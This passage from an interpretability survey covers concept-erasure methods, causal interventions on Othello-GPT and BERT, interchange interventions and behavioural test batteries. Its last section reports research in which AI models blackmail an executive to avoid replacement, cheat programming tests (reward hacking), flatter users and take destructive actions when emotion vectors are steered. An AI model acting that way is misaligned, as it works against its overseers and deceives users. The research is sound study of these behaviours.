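Here $\mu$ is the average activation. $S$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $Q$ keeps only the directions that vary with the labels, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property, the formula removes at most one direction. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, it removed 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions and still left the tags partly readable.

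Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original BERT tests with all three methods. Each cell gives word accuracy after erasing the property, then after removing as many random directions:

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
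| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones INLP found, probably because INLP's directions overlap, unlike the random ones. For dependency labels, removing 779 INLP directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 629, so the control, which removed the same number of random directions, eliminated more dimensions than INLP did.

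Erasing dependency labels with the gentler methods lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while random removal barely affects it. INLP had given no clear answer for this property. Returning the labels brought accuracy back to at least 96.5% for all three properties. The new results also suggest that the original effects were far too large. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points in 2020, but by only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. These figures come from single runs, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to repeat the tests on named entities and phrase boundaries.

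The random control is still imperfect because it removes the same number of directions but changes the vectors less. For dependency labels, the average cosine similarity between the edited and original vectors was 0.97 after random removal, 0.92 after LEACE and 0.83 after mean projection. A control that changed the vectors by the same amount would be a fairer comparison.

### Completeness against selectivity

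A good erasure is both complete and selective. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, by Canby, Davies and colleagues, calculates both scores with probes trained separately from the erasure. For a property with $k$ possible values, let $q$ be the probe's output after erasure and $u$ the uniform distribution. Completeness is

$$C=1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\mathrm{TV}(q,u)$$

If a probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after someone erases grammatical number, the total variation from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Selectivity applies to a property that should survive. If its probe's output changes from $p$ to $r$, and $m$ is the largest total variation possible from $p$, then

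$$S=1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(r,p)}{m}$$

Fully erasing one property can conflict with preserving others when their directions overlap. Suppose the directions for gender and profession have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Projecting out gender then removes $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the squared length of the profession direction. A partial erasure would preserve more of the profession direction, but also more of the gender direction.

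Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and checked whether the number of the nearer noun ("keys") stayed intact. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same kind of classifiers but pushes the vector towards the opposite value, from singular to plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

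INLP's low score may be partly due to the probe. English has no nouns without grammatical number, so the probe's training data included no vectors like the ones that erasure creates, and its confident output on them may mean little. Changing a property to another value instead of erasing it avoids this problem, but it tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour, which Barez and colleagues distinguish from the effect of removing the information.

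*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. Its intervention doesn't require training a probe. It changes the activations to favour one output word over another, such as "are" over "is". This only works when the property has corresponding output words, so it doesn't help with a function that has none.

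### Removing heads instead of directions

Erasure can also target components. *Probing via Prompting*, by Li, Cotterell and Sachan, looks for the 96 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads that best support a linguistic task. It then removes them and measures next-word loss on encyclopedia text. Without the 96 heads chosen for part-of-speech tagging, the model labeled only 1.9% of words correctly, worse than always guessing the most common tag.

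| Heads removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 96 random heads | 3.52 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 3.62 |
| Phrase types | 3.75 |
| Part of speech | 3.79 |
| Coreference (which words refer to the same thing) | 3.97 |
| Named entities | 4.22 |

Removing any of the five sets did more damage than removing random heads, and again the order didn't match probe accuracy. But random removal already accounts for 83% to 97% of each increase. It lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 1 in 31 to 1 in 1,000, while removing the part-of-speech heads lowers it to about 1 in 1,350. Like the dependency test, this compares two badly broken models. A difference would be easier to interpret if only a handful of heads were removed, because the model would still work.

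### Correlated properties disappear too

A classifier trained to detect one property will use any information that helps, including other properties correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* how this can produce a false positive. They trained a model to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, using examples that either all contained a negation word such as "nobody" or all lacked one. Negation therefore could not help the model with the task, and erasing it should have done no harm.

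INLP eventually reduced the model to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. The negation classifier had also picked up features of contradiction, so INLP removed those too. Kumar and colleagues prove that the classifier can use contradiction features even when the negation features alone would give perfect accuracy, because the extra features let it separate examples with and without negation by a wider margin.

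Neither of the original controls reliably catches this error. Removing random directions looks harmless because they rarely overlap with the contradiction features. Returning the negation label can restore accuracy for the wrong reason. If negation and contradiction agree in 80% of cases, a retrained layer can reach 80% accuracy just by copying the label.

LEACE has the same weakness because it makes the class means equal, which removes every average difference between the classes, whatever its source. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses a variant called SPLINCE, which preserves the relationship between the activations and a chosen task label. To use it, the researcher has to know what to protect, which is hard when the task is predicting any word. It is often more practical to balance the data used for the erasure, for example on word length and frequency.

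### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same mean and still differ. Suppose an activation is −1 or +1 equally often for nouns and always 0 for verbs. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but an MLP block can still distinguish the groups using the value's distance from zero. This matters most in the earlier and middle layers, because several more MLP blocks process the activations after them.

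Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, erased gender, sycophancy and safety labels from the middle layers of 13 language models, then trained new non-linear probes to measure what remained. On average, the probes were about 18 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label when the erasure method was LEACE, and about 14 points more accurate when it was INLP.

Avitan and colleagues' own method follows the gradient of a non-linear probe, but moves each activation only in directions in which similar natural activations vary. Their results show the conflict between completeness and selectivity, since gender is hard to erase from a model's activations on biographies without also losing profession. When they allowed profession accuracy to fall by at most 1 point, the strongest version of the method reduced gender accuracy to chance in 3 of 13 models. With a limit of 5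 points, it did so in 12. They judge success by probes of one type, so a different probe might still find the property.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can have an AUROC above chance after LEACE. Suppose a score is always 0 for verbs, while for nouns it is +1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a random noun outscores a random verb 75% of the time.

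Incomplete erasure can make a property look less important than it is. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tries to erase from five models the information about whether a statement is correct. After 32 rounds of INLP, probes still had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75. RLACE, which searches for the projection that most hurts a linear classifier, lowered the AUROC to about 0.5, which is chance. If the models' predictions had stayed the same after INLP, the models could still have been using the remaining information.

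### When the model uses the property earlier

Erasing a property from the last layer cannot undo what earlier layers have already done with it. A model might use phrase boundaries in layer 6 to choose between two meanings of a word, then use only the chosen meaning to make its prediction. The boundaries would still be readable in the last layer, but erasing them there would not change the prediction.

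Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the test at each of BERT's 12 layers. With words hidden, erasing phrase starts did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, and erasing phrase ends did the most at layer 6, although the effect of phrase starts was small. With words visible, erasing coarse part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points. Belrose and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 with LEACE, but at layer 6 when they replicated the test with INLP. So the choice of eraser can change the conclusion about where a model uses a property.

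Erasing from an early layer has the opposite problem, because later layers may rebuild the property. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the input words visible, new probes at later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a faster recovery. Erasing a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent with LEACE cut the variance that a new linear probe could explain from 90% to zero, but after one more attention step the property was almost as readable as before. If predictions survive an early erasure, a researcher should probe the later layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the property.

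Belrose and colleagues prevent linear recovery by applying LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit each eraser to activations that have already passed through the earlier erasers. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20.

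The Pythia result is too large to come only from losing part-of-speech information, so scrubbing must have damaged something else too. Predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone gives a loss of 2.66, and a model missing only part-of-speech information should do at least that well.

Testing an ability that should survive the erasure can expose unintended damage. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erases syntactic information from translation models' activations, then trains a linear classifier to translate individual words from the edited activations. The classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, so the erasure left most information about word meaning intact.

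## Can a hidden variable be tested through the outputs it should change?

An erasure experiment can show that a model's predictions depend on a property, but it doesn't specify what the new predictions should be. In a more demanding test, the researcher sets the property to a different value and predicts in advance which output should follow. Suppose a model marks "book" as a verb in "they book" and uses that mark to choose the next word. If the researcher changes the mark to "noun" without changing the text, "is" should become more likely and "a" less likely. General damage would also raise the flip rate and the KL divergence, but there is no particular reason to expect it to favour "is".

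Part of speech is a hidden variable here because the model computes it as an intermediate step but never outputs it. To test such a variable, a researcher needs a way to set it and a hypothesis about how the rest of the model uses it. The researcher can then check whether setting the variable changes an output the model already produces in the way the hypothesis predicts.

### A board that the model never outputs

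The best-known example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model receives a list of moves and predicts the next one. It is not given the board or the rules. Its 60 tokens stand for the squares where a player can place a disc, so it has no token for "this square is black". Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a model trained on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate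 of only 0.02%.

A probe with one hidden layer could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the state of one square in the internal board. They adjusted the activations $x$ by gradient descent until the probe reported the altered board $B'$:

$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L\big(p(x),B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

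Here $\mathcal L$ measures how far the probe's output $p(x)$ is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The best results came from repeating the edit at each of the last five layers. After a single edit, later layers can bring back information about the real board.

The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal on the altered board. If there are $N$ of them, the model's $N$ most likely moves should be the same ones. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves in the model's list and the legal moves missing from it, averaged over 1,000 cases of each type:

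| Altered board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Both lists have $N$ moves, so every wrong move counts twice. The edit therefore reduced the average on reachable boards from 1.34 wrong moves to 0.06.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the board, partly because the probe learned only from board positions. Nobody adjusted the edit to produce particular moves, so the match with the rules is independent evidence. The unreachable boards also show that the edit doesn't merely trigger the memory of a similar game.

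### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's code for the board was non-linear, because the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear code by changing the labels. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the black and white labels.

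To see why the labels matter, suppose a direction has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc has the value +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc has the reverse. Both colours average about zero over a game, so a linear probe for colour learns almost nothing from this direction. A non-linear probe can combine it with information about whose turn it is.

The new labels also made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream. Changing a disc's colour this way worked about as well as gradient descent had, reducing the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10. Removing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

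The board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. It may use a shortcut when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors. A successful edit therefore shows that the model can use a variable, but other routes may lead to the same output.

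### Relative clauses and the choice of verb

Natural language rarely has rules as complete as Othello's, but grammar allows some precise predictions. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the words "the officers love" form a relative clause. The verb "is" lies outside that clause, so it must agree with "skater". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause should be more likely to choose "are", which agrees with "officers".

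Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested this prediction in BERT. They hid the verb and used AlterRep to push the activations at that position towards "inside the clause" or "outside the clause". The directions came from classifiers trained on sentences in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural. This made it less likely that the edit would change grammatical number directly. The readout was the share of probability on the wrong verb:

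$$P(\text{error})=\frac{P(\text{wrong verb})}{P(\text{wrong verb})+P(\text{right verb})}$$

The "inside" edit raised this error by up to 14 percentage points, from an average of about 8%, with the largest effect at layer 7. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, but the error was already low. Among sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered it by up to 16 points.

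Ravfogel and colleagues also predicted which sentences the edits should not affect. If both nouns are plural, the verb should be "are" whether or not it is inside the clause. The edits had no significant effect on such sentences or on sentences without relative clauses. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT's encoding is partly shared across types.

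The effect was much weaker than in Othello, since BERT still usually preferred the right verb after the "inside" edit. But it was specific, because a direction that simply favoured "are" would reduce errors in "The officers that love the skater are nice", whereas the "inside" edit should increase them. The effect appeared only in the middle layers, although probes could detect the clause boundaries at every layer.

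### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction generalizes this strategy. The researcher writes an algorithm that might describe the network, then assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network's activations. An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it has on another input. The researcher does this in the network with a form of patching, and in the algorithm by changing the corresponding variable and calculating the new answer.

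Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that makes a good example. The input has four items, and the answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. The hypothesis is that the network first checks each pair and then compares the results:

| Input | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
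| Original: 4, 4, 7, 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual: 3, 8, 5, 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Original with the counterfactual's first result | No | No | Yes |

Both inputs give the answer "no", but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the interchange. If the network switches to "yes", copying either answer could not explain the change.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the intervention. For original inputs $o_i$ and counterfactual inputs $c_i$, it is

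$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[\mathcal L_{F\leftarrow F(c_i)}(o_i)=\mathcal H_{A\leftarrow A(c_i)}(o_i)\right]$$

$\mathcal L$ is the network's output, $\mathcal H$ is the algorithm's output, and $F$ is the part of the activations that should contain the variable $A$.

The score needs a baseline, because an intervention with no effect on a perfectly accurate network would score 50% if the algorithm predicts a changed answer on only half the pairs. An average can also hide a group of inputs on which the hypothesis always fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for subsets of inputs on which every interchange gives the predicted result.

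### Beer, coffee and tea

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used interchange interventions to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answers questions about characters' beliefs. In one original story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and the correct answer is coffee. In the counterfactual story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, but the correct answer is tea.

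The hypothesis is that the model labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs. When asked the question, the model would first find the ordering ID of the correct drink, such as "second", and then use it to retrieve the word "coffee". The ordering ID is the hidden variable because the model outputs a drink and never its position in the story.

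They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the counterfactual run into the original run. If this copies the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it copies the label "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink of the original story and answer "beer", which is not the answer to either story.

Copying the activation at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56. The "beer" result is especially informative because neither a copied answer nor general damage would be likely to produce it so consistently.

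Further experiments tested where the model stores the labels before it reaches the end of the prompt. The hypothesis is that the model keeps two copies of the labels for a person and container, one with the drink and one with the question, and finds the right drink by matching them. In one test, the counterfactual story had the same drinks but told the two events in the opposite order. Copying the activations at the drink words changed the answer to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

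In another test, Prakash and colleagues changed the labels at the names and containers. If the model then recomputes everything else, both copies change together and still match, so the answer should remain "coffee". If the activations at the drink words are held fixed, only one copy changes and the answer should become "beer". The answer switched to "beer" at layers 20 to 34 when they held those activations fixed, but not when they let them change. Correctly predicting both results is a harder test for a hypothesis than predicting only that the answer will change.

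Some stories also state whether one character can see the other's actions. Prakash and colleagues took stories in which the character could not see and the answer was "unknown", then copied in activations from versions in which the character could. Copying activations from the sentence about visibility changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those from the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, neither worked alone, but copying both together did. This is consistent with the proposed explanation, which is again a pair of matching labels.

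The results are limited because the stories follow simple templates and the experiments include only those that the model answers correctly. The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. On BigToM, a more varied set of stories, the interventions worked at similar layers in Llama-3-70B, but the directions that contained the labels were substantially different. A direction found with one set of stories may therefore be a poor readout for another.

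In the stories without visibility, a program that only looks up what Carla put in the cup makes the same predictions as one that tracks her beliefs. Those experiments are therefore evidence of a lookup mechanism, but they don't show that it represents beliefs. The visibility experiments bear more directly on belief, though Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what information the model retrieves there.

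### When the consequences are unclear

One objection is that researchers must know too much in advance to use the method. They can work out the correct moves for any Othello board from the rules, but they have no such rules for how a model should reply when its internal representation of despair increases. For functions like this, they may only be able to predict the direction of a change, or a looser pattern across many behavioural tests.

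A complete theory isn't always necessary, however. Ravfogel and colleagues needed to know only one consequence of clause boundaries, the choice of verb, even though BERT may use the boundaries for many other things.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The model may not use the variable, may use it for something else, or may store it in a form that the edit misses. Ravfogel and colleagues raise the last possibility about their own linear edits. Comparing the model with a similar one in which the edit works can help. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Linear probes read the board from the first layer of a one-layer model about as well as from the first layer of larger models, but editing the board did not control the one-layer model's moves. The same kind of edit worked in a four-layer model, which makes it more likely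 that the one-layer model doesn't use the board.

### When two variables predict the same change

A correct prediction can also support more than one hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT records which discs the latest move has flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, errors measured against a board where that disc had the other colour fell from 1.686 to 0.486. But "this disc was not flipped" and "this disc has the other colour" imply the same board, so the new moves alone don't show which variable the later layers read.

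The solution is to choose cases where the hypotheses predict different outputs. For example, if the latest move did not flip a disc, changing the disc's colour should still change the legal moves, but the "flipped" variable does not predict this. In the story about beer and tea, the ordering ID and the drink itself also lead to different answers.

IIA does not solve this problem because it compares only final outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score ignores the algorithm's internal variables and how they are connected. *PLOT* (2026) treats a high IIA as support for a hypothesis on the tested pairs, not as proof that the network implements the algorithm.

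### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The most serious objection concerns how researchers find the variable in the first place. They often don't know which part of the activations contains it, so they train a mapping to find it. In distributed alignment search, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes, an invertible function $\phi$ converts activations into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some coordinates with those from the counterfactual run and converts the result back:

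$$h'=\phi^{-1}\Big(M\phi(h_c)+(I-M)\phi(h_o)\Big)$$

$M$ selects the coordinates to replace, and $h_o$ and $h_c$ are the original and counterfactual activations. The network's weights stay fixed, while training adjusts $\phi$ to make the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. This differs from the Othello experiments, where the probe never learned from the moves used in the final test.

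Usually $\phi$ is a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, unrestricted mappings allow any algorithm to be fitted perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

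The proof depends on the freedom to choose the mapping $\phi$. If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough $\phi$ can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output, and select an activation that makes the network give the same output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested a version of the John and Mary task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the answer. With a flexible non-linear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible mapping gave a nearly perfect score throughout training. With a linear mapping,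 the score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

In the task with two pairs, the variables seemed harder to find with linear mappings in the third layer of a small trained network. Non-linear mappings fitted almost perfectly at every layer, which removed this apparent evidence about where the variables were. A flexible mapping can learn the task itself, as a large probe can.

### Which restrictions help?

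The simplest response to this objection is to restrict the mapping to linear functions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers found a linear code in Othello-GPT once they used better labels, which is a reason not to give up on linear codes too early. But the 2025 paper also cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear codes, which a linear mapping would miss. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains non-linear mappings through interchange interventions, so the objection applies to methods in current use.

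Requiring the mapping to be linear does not fully prevent false matches either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one example, the mapping makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive but fail on some tasks that need a more flexible mapping. Adding a general linear transformation to the rotation makes a false match more likely. Training on outputs can also produce misleading directions in other kinds of interventions.

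Another restriction is to use a stricter definition, constructive abstraction, which assigns every variable its own separate block of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not show where the network represents each variable. Requiring separate blocks makes the claim more specific, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem already allows them after the mapping has rearranged the activations, so the restriction has little force unless the researcher also limits the mapping.

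Testing on new inputs is more useful. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear mapping had low IIA because what it had learned about the training names did not carry over. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

Researchers can also avoid fitting the mapping to the output they intend to test. Li and colleagues trained their probe on boards and then tested moves. Prakash and colleagues learned smaller sets of directions from the predicted answers, but they also obtained "beer" by copying the whole activation vector, which involves no trained mapping. However, a whole vector carries many variables, so the result identifies the relevant one only if the stories distinguish it from the alternatives.

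If a trained mapping is necessary, an untrained network is a useful control, as it is for probes. The researcher trains an equally flexible mapping on the untrained network and compares the two mappings' scores on new inputs.

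## What can a battery of behavioural tests show?

A hypothesis about a component can predict a pattern of results across many tests, even without rules as exact as those of Othello. For example, steering a model towards despair might change its risky decisions under pressure without affecting its arithmetic. A behavioural battery checks many such predictions together, and the evidence is which scores change and which stay the same.

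### Single and double dissociation

The researcher first lists tests whose results should change if the component has the proposed function, and the direction of each change. The battery also needs controls, which are tests whose results should stay the same. The best controls resemble the first group in everything except the function. For a head that might track parts of speech, a test of singular and plural verbs is a better control than history questions, because its sentences are similar to those in the part-of-speech tests.

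The researcher then repeats the tests on matched random components and at several doses, such as different steering strengths or numbers of ablated components. If the target score falls at low doses and the control scores fall only at high ones, testing only at a high dose would hide the difference.

Here are some invented accuracies:

| Ablated | Noun or verb? | Singular or plural? |
|---|---|---|
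| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Head A | 60% | 88% |
| Head B | 89% | 62% |
| Random heads, average | 88% | 89% |

Ablating head A lowers performance on one test but not the other, which is a single dissociation. This supports the claim that head A matters more for the first test than for the second. But the first test may simply be more sensitive to damage, so that any damage to the model would lower performance there first.

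Heads A and B together give a double dissociation, which is harder to explain by fragility. Suppose each fall in accuracy were the product of how disruptive the ablation is, $a$, and how fragile the test is, $b$:

$$\Delta_{\text{head},\,\text{test}}=a_{\text{head}}\;b_{\text{test}}$$

If the two tests depended on the same components, the score on the more fragile test would fall further whichever head the researcher ablated. In the table, the test with the larger drop differs between heads, so the two tests must depend on at least partly different components.

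### Do circuits dissociate?

Li and Subramani's six-task comparison, described earlier, is a battery of this kind because the components selected for each task served as controls for the others. Single neurons were fairly specific to their tasks, but attention heads and MLP blocks were not.

A random control alone would have made the results look better. For most tasks, ablating the selected heads and blocks lowered accuracy more than ablating random ones of the same number and type. But components selected for another task are a stricter control, because they are known to matter for something, while random components may do little for any task.

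The selected sets also overlapped heavily across tasks. With one selection method, the sets for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared components divided by all components in either set). The sets that two selection methods chose for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six tasks' sets, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani then ablated only the components that belonged to one task's set and not to another's. For most tasks, this harmed performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. Although the averages for neurons don't show it, ablating the neurons selected for the John and Mary task left accuracy on that task unchanged, so those neurons were not necessary for it.

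### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Those six tasks have right answers. Emotion has none, so Sofroniew and colleagues had to assemble indirect tests. They began with 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for an emotion. The vector for emotion $k$ is the difference between its average $\bar h_k$ and the average over all emotions:

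$$v_k=\bar h_k-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171}\bar h_j$$

Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

One check varied a single number in a prompt, the dose of Tylenol a user mentions taking, from safe to life-threatening. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The rest of the wording stayed the same, so the vectors were not just responding to emotional words.

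The first behavioural test measured the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ratings (r = −0.74).

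They then divided the activities into two equal groups and steered the model only at the tokens that named activities in one group, using 35 of the vectors, each at a strength of 0.5. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with its original correlation with preference.

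General damage is a poor explanation for this pattern. All the vectors had the same strength, yet some raised the ratings and others lowered them, in roughly the order that the unsteered data predicted.

The battery also tested for harmful behaviour. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, although Sofroniew and colleagues note that the released version rarely does so. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, while steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

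A second scenario gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly but whose tests it could pass by cheating (reward hacking). The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and subsided once a cheating solution passed. Steering with this vector increased cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

The third behaviour was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. According to the summary in *The Geometry of Yes*, suppressing vectors for positive emotions reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Without a measure of harshness, the reduction would have looked like a targeted improvement.

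*Gemotions*, an outside replication, ran the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The model blackmailed in 86% of unsteered runs. Adding desperation raised this to 89% and subtracting calm raised it to 91%, while adding calm lowered it to 82%. The directions match the Claude results, but the high starting rate left little room for an increase. With 100 runs per condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 82% and 91% would be about 9 points, as large as the difference itself.

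### Emotion, tone or situation?

These effects could come from specific emotion concepts or from something broader, such as valence (how positive or negative a state is). Valence is the main axis along which the 171 vectors differ. It accounts for 26% of their variation, and positions along it correlate with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are at 0.81.

Valence alone could explain the correlation of 0.85 in the preference test. Suppose each emotion vector combines a shared valence direction $v$ with a part of its own, $u_k$:

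$$v_k=c_k\,v+u_k$$

If only $v$ affects preferences, steering with emotion $k$ changes the ratings in proportion to $c_k$. A vector with a large $c_k$ is also more active on activities that the model already prefers. The two quantities are then correlated across emotions, even if $u_k$ has no effect.

Vectors for different emotions can also turn out to be nearly the same. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a follow-up on the small open model Gemma-2-2B, extracted vectors for "calm" and "confident". Their cosine similarity was 0.11 when extracted from 100 hand-written pairs of stories but 0.88 when extracted from 500 machine-written pairs. The vectors from the larger set mostly captured valence.

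The blackmail results are better evidence for distinct concepts. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, but adding "desperate" and subtracting "nervous" each increased blackmail. If negativity in general drove the behaviour, subtracting "nervous" should have reduced it. Anger produced a different pattern, in which moderate amounts increased blackmail but large amounts led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

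Subtracting "calm" produced cheating along with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by as much, but sometimes in replies that sounded composed, so emotional wording does not fully explain the cheating.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that the vectors may instead track situations, such as having few options left, which people usually describe in emotional language. The "desperate" vector would then become less active after a successful cheat because the model now has a way forward. Peiris notes that in Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, steering with "paranoia", an emotion, had the same effect on how often the model took destructive actions as steering with "perfectionist", a personality trait. Both might put the model in a cautious context. This result weakens the claim that the effect is specific to emotion,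 but two different mechanisms could also lead to the same cautious behaviour.

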